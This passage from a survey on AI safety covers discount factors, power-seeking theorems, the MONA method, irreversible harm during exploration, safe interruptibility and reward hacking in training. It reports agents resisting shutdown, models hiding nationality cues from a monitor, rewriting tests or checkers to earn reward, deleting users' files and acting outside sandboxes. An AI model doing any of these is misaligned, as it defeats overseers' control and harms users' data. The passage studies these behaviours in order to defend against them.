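Similar arithmetic applies to shutdown. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it runs, its future after the current step is worth γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, 9 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.5. The agent would give up as much as that in immediate reward to stay on. At 0.5 it would still resist shutdown if resisting lost it less than 1 in reward, and the reason to resist disappears only at γ = 0.

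A low discount factor also fails to deter an agent if the prize is big enough or close enough. At a discount factor of 0.5, any prize above 2,046 makes the ten-step grab worthwhile. If the agent can finish the grab in three steps, the original prize of 100 is enough, because it is then worth 12.5 and the agent loses only 1.75 by pursuing it. Discounting applies per step, so an agent that gets more done in each step can carry out bigger plans at the same discount factor.

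The last column of the table shows the drawback. Suppose a shortcut, such as skipping backups, gains the agent 1 now and causes a loss of 100 twenty steps later. The agent refuses the shortcut with a discount factor of 0.9 but takes it with a discount factor of 0.5, even though its reward includes the full loss when it happens. A short time horizon therefore removes the agent's motive to prevent distant harm along with its motive to pursue long schemes.

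*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly criticizes developers for training chatbots with heavy reliance on people's immediate judgments of single responses, which leave out delayed and cumulative effects on users. A designer can correct for this by penalizing a harmful action as soon as the agent takes it, but only if someone foresees the harm.

### How the power-seeking theorems depend on discounting

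Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of when agents have a reason to seek power. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the part it gets for being in s. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end such as shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states where it would then stay forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

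Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, most reward functions favor actions that keep more options open. "Most" here means that when any reward function's rewards are shuffled among states, at least as many of the resulting functions favor the action with more options as favor the alternative.

A small example shows how the discount factor γ affects an agent's willingness to be shut down. Suppose the agent can accept shutdown, which is permanent, or keep running, pass through a corridor and settle in any of nine other states. The rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. A perfectly patient agent accepts shutdown only if it has the highest reward of the ten final states, which happens 10% of the time. An agent with γ = 0 compares shutdown only with the corridor, so it accepts 50% of the time. For agents between these extremes, the chance of accepting is 0.5 − 0.4γ,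 which is 30% at γ = 0.5 and 14% at γ = 0.9.

The theorems are strongest for patient agents. One holds at every discount factor, but it requires the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after the other, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. Their result on avoiding shutdown covers many more environments, including the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favor staying alive, but it applies only when the discount factor γ is 1 and the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. They conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 also tend to gather resources.

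So the theory gives less reason to worry about impatient agents, but it doesn't show that they are safe. In the corridor example, an agent with γ = 0.5 still has a reason to avoid shutdown 70% of the time. The theory also concerns optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. And it treats all shuffled versions of a reward function alike, but designers try to pick a good one.

Keeping options open can be good for people as well. Turner and colleagues point out that their theorem suggests an optimal robot will tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. At γ = 0, the robot loses this reason to be careful.

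Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the discount factor affects which actions count as seeking power. An impatient agent may gather short-term power, while a patient one builds long-term power. For example, the impatient agent might copy a password that opens ten files right away, while the patient one spends weeks earning an administrator's trust. Turner also shows how to transfer incentives from one discount factor to another, much as a prize above 2,046 restores the motive for the grab at a discount factor of 0.5. Designers can therefore infer little about an agent's safety from its discount factor unless they also know what rewards it can reach.

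### Why shorter plans can give better results

Designers would adopt short horizons more readily if doing so didn't reduce performance, and short horizons sometimes improve it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor designers use to judge results from the one the agent uses to plan. If the agent knew exactly how its world worked, it should plan with the designers' discount factor. If it has to estimate this from limited data, a lower discount factor, and so a shorter horizon, can give better results by the designers' standard.

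The reason is overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. When the discount factor γ is 0 and no rewards are tied, the only optimal policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every situation. As γ rises, more policies can look best, depending on what the agent's model predicts. With ten situations and two actions in each, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal at a high enough γ. An agent that uses a noisy model to choose among many policies tends to pick one that the model overrates, just as an agent with a flawed proxy tends to pick an overrated plan.

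Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with perfect planning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ₀ − γ) ÷ ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2R ÷ (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here γ₀ is the designers' discount factor, γ is the one used for planning, and R is the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, N is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has seen the result of each action in each situation. The term with γ₀ is the loss from planning too shortsightedly, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The term with the square root is the loss from a poor model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ is usually between zero and γ₀ and rises as the data accumulate.

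The researchers checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with a γ₀ of 0.99. The agents estimated their models from 5 to 50 short records of random behavior. On average, the best discount factor for planning stayed below about 0.65 and rose with the number of records. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger task where the agent had an accurate model but could simulate only some of the possible futures. A moderate planning depth scored highest, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

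Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend this analysis and conclude that shorter horizons may be especially useful when an agent sees only part of its situation, as most real agents do. They also point out that an agent gains nothing by planning ahead, and can use γ = 0, if its actions don't affect which situation comes next. Some product recommendation systems come close to meeting this condition.

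All these results concern random errors in the agent's picture of the world, which more data will reduce. But an agent that understands its world perfectly can still hack a flawed proxy reward, and will probably do it more reliably. Short horizons sacrifice less performance when an agent has little data, but this statistical argument for them weakens as the agent learns more, which is when long schemes become more plausible.

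### MONA: one step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without losing useful long-term plans. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, MONA trains the agent to maximize

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

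One training method is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 and adding a reward from an overseer for each step. The overseer, a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, in which no step earns the reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving the current step.

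They tested the method in three environments designed to bring out such hacks. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that earned reward for passing them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness, and this grade counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

Suppose thorough and easy tests would each earn 0.09, and the program would pass 60% of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits writing easy tests with 1.09 and writing thorough tests with 0.69, so the model learns to write easy ones. MONA credits either choice with 0.09, which removes the reason to prefer easy tests. In the experiment, ordinary training likewise produced easy tests, and programs that did well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's programs scored lower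 on the model's own tests and higher on the separate ones.

In another environment, the model removed the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, but whether the applicant had money left over predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely detected this. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect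 on its performance.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast between the two methods from the published data, then replaced the exact approval scores with ones that a simple model had learned from examples:

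| Training | Hacked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely completes the task may also be unable to carry out the hack. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might bring back either the intended behavior or the hacking. Which of the two returns is the most important question for using MONA outside a toy problem, because in practice approval has to come from imperfect people or models.

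The source of the approval matters too. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model reached from the rewritten application. The hints about nationality came back because they helped the copy reach the rewarded decision. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible in advance, not whether it worked.

This rule lowers performance, because an overseer can't approve a brilliant step without understanding why it is good. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once beat a champion with the help of a move that baffled experts, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have trouble finding such a move. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its teachers, and they prove that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert could continue after each step. In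 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Horizons between one step and the whole task

Designers can also let the agent optimize over a fixed number of steps and use approval to account for everything beyond them. Rewards past this cutoff don't count, however large they are, whereas with a discount factor such as γ = 0.5, a large enough reward can outweigh any delay. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made hacking more likely. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at least one horizon still gave good performance without hacking.

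Shortening the horizon doesn't always lower an agent's total reward, even in theory. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead takes the better path by luck and gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent might similarly stumble into a hack longer than its horizon if the early steps happen to bring high reward. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for long hacks, but because it can happen, they can't prove that a short horizon rules such hacks out.

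Short-sighted training may also produce an agent with long-term aims. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model might also pursue a hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere in its training, a point for which Farquhar and colleagues cite researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of short-sighted training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers the same objection to a related design, an AI predictor whose training never rewards it for how its predictions affect the world. Such a network might still develop an internal process that pursues goals the training never rewarded.

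A short horizon is also different from a short working time. An agent with γ = 0 can run for a million steps and choose greedily at every one. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents strayed from their tasks more often the longer they worked. A time limit addresses this more directly than a lower discount factor, which might leave the agent working just as long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, concludes that no general, tested theory yet explains why they get worse over long runs.

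### Impatience and quick hacks

The main objection to short horizons is that many hacks are quick, while honest work often takes time. Suppose a coding agent can fix a program properly in eight steps and then earn 10, or rewrite the test right away and earn 6. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the honest fix is worth 9.2, so the agent does the work, but at γ = 0.9 the fix is worth only 4.3, so it cheats. The agent starts cheating when γ falls below about 0.94, well above the 0.71 at which it gives up the resource grab. A designer who lowers γ far enough to prevent the grab would therefore cause the cheating.

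Heath makes the same point about MONA: a short horizon alone isn't enough, because an agent can still find hacks that earn reward immediately. In one of the original test environments, the model can write a program that just lists the expected answer to each test, which takes a single step. Flattering a user is also a one-step hack if the user's rating is the reward.

An overseer's approval can make up for the delayed reward of honest work by rewarding each useful step as the agent takes it. But the overseer then has to notice when a single step is a hack, and MONA doesn't help with that. Farquhar and colleagues expect one-step hacks to be easier to catch than long ones, as long as designers keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The more an agent can do in one step, the shorter the steps have to be, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short they must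 be for agents far more capable than people.

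## The case that exploring agents do irreversible harm

An agent with a short horizon doesn't value long-term schemes, but it can still do permanent damage with a single careless step. This is the main objection to every kind of exploratory design, because exploring is safe only where someone can undo the agent's mistakes. Even an agent whose reward captures exactly what people want has to learn which actions cause disasters, and it can't safely learn this by trying them.

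### Ergodicity

Most theory about learning agents assumes that they can recover from any mistake. A common version of this assumption is ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any situation to any other. This is true in a maze with no one-way doors, but not on a road, because a car can't undo a crash.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, in some form, that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Most algorithms with performance guarantees essentially try every possible behavior, which works if later success can make up for any early failure. In the simplest models, actions have no permanent effect, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains. Models that allow lasting effects usually assume that the agent can reverse them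 or that someone periodically resets it.

Without such an assumption, even a little random exploration is deadly. Suppose an agent acts at random on 5% of its steps, one action in 20 is fatal, and its deliberate choices are always safe. It has a 0.25% chance of dying at each step, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is

0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

Exploring less over time does not fully solve the problem. If the chance of a random action at step t is 1/t, the agent has a 69% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 49% chance of surviving a million. Its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero because the terms 1/t add up to infinity. If the chance of a random action is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 92% chance of surviving forever, but it takes fewer than two random actions on average in its whole life, which is too few to learn much.

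A novelty bonus doesn't help an agent avoid fatal actions, because it is largest for untried actions, which include every fatal one. The agent needs some other way to know which actions are dangerous. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes the two in advance, no method of choosing can guarantee a good result.

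### Why thorough explorers meet disaster

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents that are sure to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. In any such world, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best it could still achieve must shrink to zero. This requirement is modest because the comparison starts from the agent's current situation. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no other policy could do better there.

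Cohen and colleagues' theorem is that, for any event, such an agent will either cause it or lose access to it, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or permanently without any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself. The event could also be a disaster for people, such as the poisoning of a river.

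The proof begins by showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it keeps returning to a room with a lever but never pulls the lever again after the ninth time. Some computable world matches the real one until the tenth pull, then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience rules this world out, and an agent in it would never get that reward. This contradicts the starting assumption that the agent becomes optimal in every computable world. The same argument covers any number of pulls and any plan that a program could carry out.

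Endless trying is fatal if one of those plans keeps a real chance of causing the disaster. If each try has a probability of at least p of destroying the agent, then

chance of surviving n tries ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to zero as n grows. With p = 0.1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is at most about 0.005%.

The theorem assumes that the real world offers no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring, because it would have nothing better to look for. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would try everything even without this assumption. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore like the knowledge-seeking agent that maximizes information gain. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

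The theorem gives no timescale for disaster, which could come in a week or in a billion years. It also doesn't apply to agents that can settle for less than optimal behavior in some worlds. Today's language models have no guarantee of becoming optimal everywhere, so the theorem doesn't predict their destruction. It does show that designers shouldn't want this guarantee for an agent in a dangerous world.

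AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis by its probability and maximizes expected reward, lacks the guarantee. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a second action that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth 0.59 on a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent permanently stops taking the risk, though it may miss a large reward.

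### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, either Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward or the mentor chooses for it. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices. For a burst of m steps under the mentor's control, it calculates

min(1, η × expected information gain ÷ m)

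where η sets how readily it defers. With η = 0.1, a five-step burst that promises 20 bits gives 0.4. The chance of deferring is a weighted average of such numbers over bursts of every length, including some that would have started a few steps earlier. The information gain covers both how the world works and how the mentor behaves.

Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, because it begins with a finite amount to learn and can't keep finding large information gains forever. Its expected reward also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, because once it can predict the results of both the mentor's choices and its own, it would notice if the mentor's were better. The proof of both guarantees requires that Mentee's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's real policy, and that Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future.

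The mentor must be safe but need not be skilled. Cohen and colleagues think people could often meet this condition even when they can't identify every danger, because they would never think of some of the most complicated and dangerous plans. This is an advantage over asking people to veto an agent's own ideas. However, Mentee's guarantees don't make it safe overall. When it isn't exploring, it may still take a disastrous action that it wrongly believes is good.

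The researchers tested an approximate version on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. Each cell also had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 on every later step, so an agent that entered five unknown cells had only a 33% chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The test shows that the method can work, but it makes the generous assumption that the mentor knows where every trap is.

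Plaut and colleagues object to guarantees that judge an agent only against what it can still achieve from its current position, because an agent that has entered "Hell" then counts as a success. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what a mentor would have earned from the same starting point. The agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is unlike those it already knows. Over time, its shortfall in reward per step and its number of questions per step both approach zero. The main added assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, though less reliably the more they differ.

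The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, the bound per step falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps if n = 1, but only after 10²² steps if n = 10. Describing a software agent's situation usually takes far more than ten numbers, so a practical version would need a much better way to recognize which situations are alike.

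### Allowing only actions that can be undone

Other methods let the agent explore by itself but limit what it may try. Cohen and colleagues list designs that permit only actions from which the agent can probably return, or only those that probably lead to familiar kinds of situations. Designers can also penalize risk, for example by having the agent maximize its reward in the worst plausible case. All of these methods depend on the agent's estimate of the danger, which is least likely to be right in unfamiliar situations.

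For software agents, designers can rate each tool in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes, with 62.1% in the lowest, which includes tools that only read information, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. Undoing an action exactly requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, so deleting a message doesn't undo it once someone has read it.

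Even a complete backup may not be enough. In one experiment, a person edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the agent's backup brought back the original text but erased the person's work. The ratings of how hard each tool's effects are to undo are drafts, and they may be too low. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of AI, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the drafts, 67 were higher and six were lower.

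Asking a person to approve every risky action is burdensome. Waghmare and Sufi applied one version of their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. That version would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about 22% of the agents' tool calls. *POLAR* (2026) automates the decision by blocking any call for which it finds no acceptable way to recover. With POLAR, the average reward on airline tasks rose for four of the six agents tested.

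Recent models show that agents can destroy data without exploring. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. The model tried to change the setting for a temporary folder and wiped the user's home folder by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores from a deliberately difficult test of whether models overwrite other people's data:

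| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Also completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced extra cautionary instructions with training, partly to let the models act more independently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions. Better judgment can therefore reduce accidental damage, but a built-in tendency to try unfamiliar actions would be another cause of it.

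### Exploring in a copy of the world

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Developers can do something similar by training agents in sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's system, which lets an agent save a sandbox at any point and later restore it as a new one. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that saves and restores an agent's surroundings, so that the agent can try several plans without their effects interfering with each other.

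Instructions that are sensible in a sandbox can be reckless outside it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to explore systematically and note which actions are irreversible. But the prompt also tells the agent not to assume how an action behaves and to "execute it and observe the actual result", so an agent that follows this rule finds out that an action is irreversible only after taking it.

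Sandboxes can also fail to contain an agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an agent free to type commands will explore dangerous ones, and recommends a filter even inside a sandbox with no internet connection. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in reinforcement-learning training took harmful actions that nobody had requested, outside its intended sandbox. In August 2026, OpenAI restarted a large, paused reinforcement-learning run after adding new safety and security requirements.

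When an agent has no copy of the world to test an action in, it can try to predict what the action will do. *R-WoM* (2025) takes this approach for agents that operate computers, because many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo. A "world model", often another language model, predicts the results of several possible actions before the agent picks one.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much such predictions help. Agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could request and ignore, or with a gate that blocked actions when the prediction looked too risky. On office-style computer tasks, scored from 0 to 100, the results were:

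| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional predictions | Safety, gate | Completion, no predictions | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer on these tasks but used about 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM.

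Foresight may not explain all the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations in the Qwen agent's feedback with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions raised safety to 90.1 but cut completion to 13.7, probably because the gate then blocked most ordinary actions. Predictions also became less reliable further ahead, though delayed harms are the ones an agent most needs to foresee. When the researchers first tested each proposed action in a separate sandbox, the agents still broke safety rules later in the task.

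### Interrupting an agent that explores

People can also stop an agent when its exploration becomes dangerous, but the agent may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside. In a simplified version, a round of sorting earns 0.6 and a completed trip outside earns 1. It rains on half of the trips, and someone then shuts the robot down and brings it in before it earns anything. A trip therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable agent might disable its off switch for the same reason.

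Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though no one will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its values. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the value of an action towards different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

If people force the robot to stop, Sarsa counts the forced stops and learns to value a trip at 0.5. Q-learning uses the best action available, so it still values the trip at 1 (with γ close to 1). Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too after a small change that makes its updates use the action the agent would have chosen itself.

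These proofs require the agent to keep exploring, and constant interruptions could stop it from doing so. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions. In one version of their schedule, after n visits to a situation, the agent explores with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with the same probability. After 100 visits, each probability is 10%, so the agent explores despite an interruption 1% of the time. After four visits, it ignores half of all interruptions, which is unacceptable if one of them was meant to prevent an explosion. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to several agents, with schedules that change very slowly.

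The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. For worlds with traps, Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result about an idealized agent in deterministic computable environments. They again compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so the agent can meet their standard even after an irreversible mistake. An off switch helps only if someone has time to use it. When an agent can erase a folder with one command, the files may be gone before anyone notices.

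## Whether more exploration in training finds more reward hacks

In a sandbox that developers can reset, an agent's mistakes do no lasting damage, but they still affect what it learns. Supporters of randomness expect varied behavior to make an agent less likely to settle on a single trick that earns more reward than it should. Critics expect the agent to find more of these tricks, some of which training will then reinforce. Both sides have a point, because randomness makes an agent try rare hacks more often and common ones less often.

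### Training can reinforce only what the agent samples

A hack that never appears in a rollout earns no reward, so training can't strengthen it. Suppose a coding agent has a 0.1% chance of rewriting the tests on any attempt. The chance that at least one of n rollouts contains the hack is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the hack turns up at least once is about 1.6% in a batch of 16 rollouts and 6% in a batch of 64. A training step usually covers several problems. With 16 problems per step, the hack turns up in 23% of steps at 16 rollouts per problem and in 64% at 64.

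How strongly training reinforces the hack depends on the other rollouts. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares rollouts of the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a hack and an honest solution both earn 1 and a failure earns 0, a single hack among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 3.9 when all the others fail. Its advantage is only 0.9 when eight of the others solve the problem honestly. Training therefore reinforces hacks most on problems that the model can't yet solve.

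Going from 16 rollouts to 64 makes the hack about four times as likely to appear. A lone hack's advantage also doubles, but because it is now one rollout in 64, its weight in the update falls by about half. The expected push towards hacking therefore roughly doubles. The same calculation applies to an excellent honest solution with a 0.1% chance per rollout, which is why developers want exploration.

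Raising the temperature increases the chance of the hack, which is 0.1% at temperature 1. If the agent makes a single choice between the hack and the ordinary approach, the softmax rule gives the hack a 0.005% chance at temperature 0.7 and a 0.3% chance at temperature 1.2. That is a 60-fold difference, far more than the fourfold difference between 16 and 64 rollouts.

Randomness can lead an agent into a hack more easily than out of one. Once training has made the hack the agent's most likely behavior, a higher temperature brings back some honest work, but that work earns no more than the hack. When every rollout in a group earns 1, all the advantages are zero, so training doesn't reinforce the honest work.

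### More rollouts and earlier hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on when hacking takes over. In each of its 325 training runs, one of two small language models, with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters, learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. The model could earn full reward by writing its own run_tests() and passing it. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the model hacked in at least half of its rollouts.

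Hacking set in earlier when the model produced more rollouts per problem. As in the batch example, the researchers' explanation is that more attempts make a rare hack more likely to appear and then be reinforced by training. However, they measured onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many attempts as a step with 16. If hacking set in at step 50 with 64 rollouts and at step 100 with 16, the model with 64 would still have made twice as many attempts before it began hacking.

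Producing more rollouts is also different from having a more random policy. All the runs used a temperature of 0.7 and a common setting that samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In the two-option example, this cutoff would remove the hack no matter how many rollouts the model produced. The study therefore suggests that more sampling finds hacks sooner, but it gives no evidence about higher temperatures or entropy bonuses.

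Deng and colleagues found that how often a model hacks before training is not enough to predict when hacking will set in during training. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach onset, while others that hardly hacked at first found the loophole and quickly exploited it. Chance also affects the timing. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, they were off by 24% on average.

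They got closer by simulating the process, with an average error of 11%. Their simulator tracks the probability of an honest solution, a hack or a failure on each problem. It draws a batch of results, then adjusts the probabilities on every problem, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast runs of the larger one.

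They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training runs, these orderings delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings, so training ran nearly twice as long before hacking took over. Accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was a relative 4.7% higher. Designers can therefore delay a hack without making the model explore less, at least in this setting.

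Putting easy problems first, a standard ordering, led to hacking sooner than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems until late in training, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already found. Their explanation is consistent with the advantages of 3.9 and 0.9 in the earlier example.

In a smaller set of 20 runs, the models could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. Most programs that passed the examples but failed other tests were just incorrect attempts at the problem. Programs with the example answers written into them were much rarer at first, but they eventually dominated training. A designer who looked only for the most frequent faults before training would have missed the hard-coded answers.

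Delaying a hack helps only if developers stop training or fix the loophole in time. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test in which chatbots earned extra reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited this loophole sooner than models that answered directly, but both eventually hacked at close to the maximum rate.

### Where the first hacks come from

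A model's earlier training also affects which hacks it is likely to try. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes the expression in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target or make the checker approve anything. The proxy reward is for passing the check, and the true reward is for correctly solving the original puzzle.

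When the researchers trained eight models directly on this proxy, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was always available. A loophole therefore poses a limited danger if the model almost never tries it.

The results changed when models first imitated worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept only the examples that passed the check, but about 1.2% of the 15,599 passed by cheating. Models that had resisted hacking still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Several then learned to hack within 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a rate of over 96%. Others continued to resist, including Llama3.1-8B, whose rate stayed close to zero.

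To test the effect of the hacking examples more carefully, Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each and varied only the share that showed cheating. All three models began hacking later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. This result and the finding in *SimHack* that initial hacking rates did not determine when hacking began can both hold, because models that start with different hacking rates may also differ in many other ways.

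Removing every cheating example before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero for the whole run and gave the highest true reward of any condition, about 0.78. The sampling settings were unchanged, so the improvement came from changing what the model tended to try.

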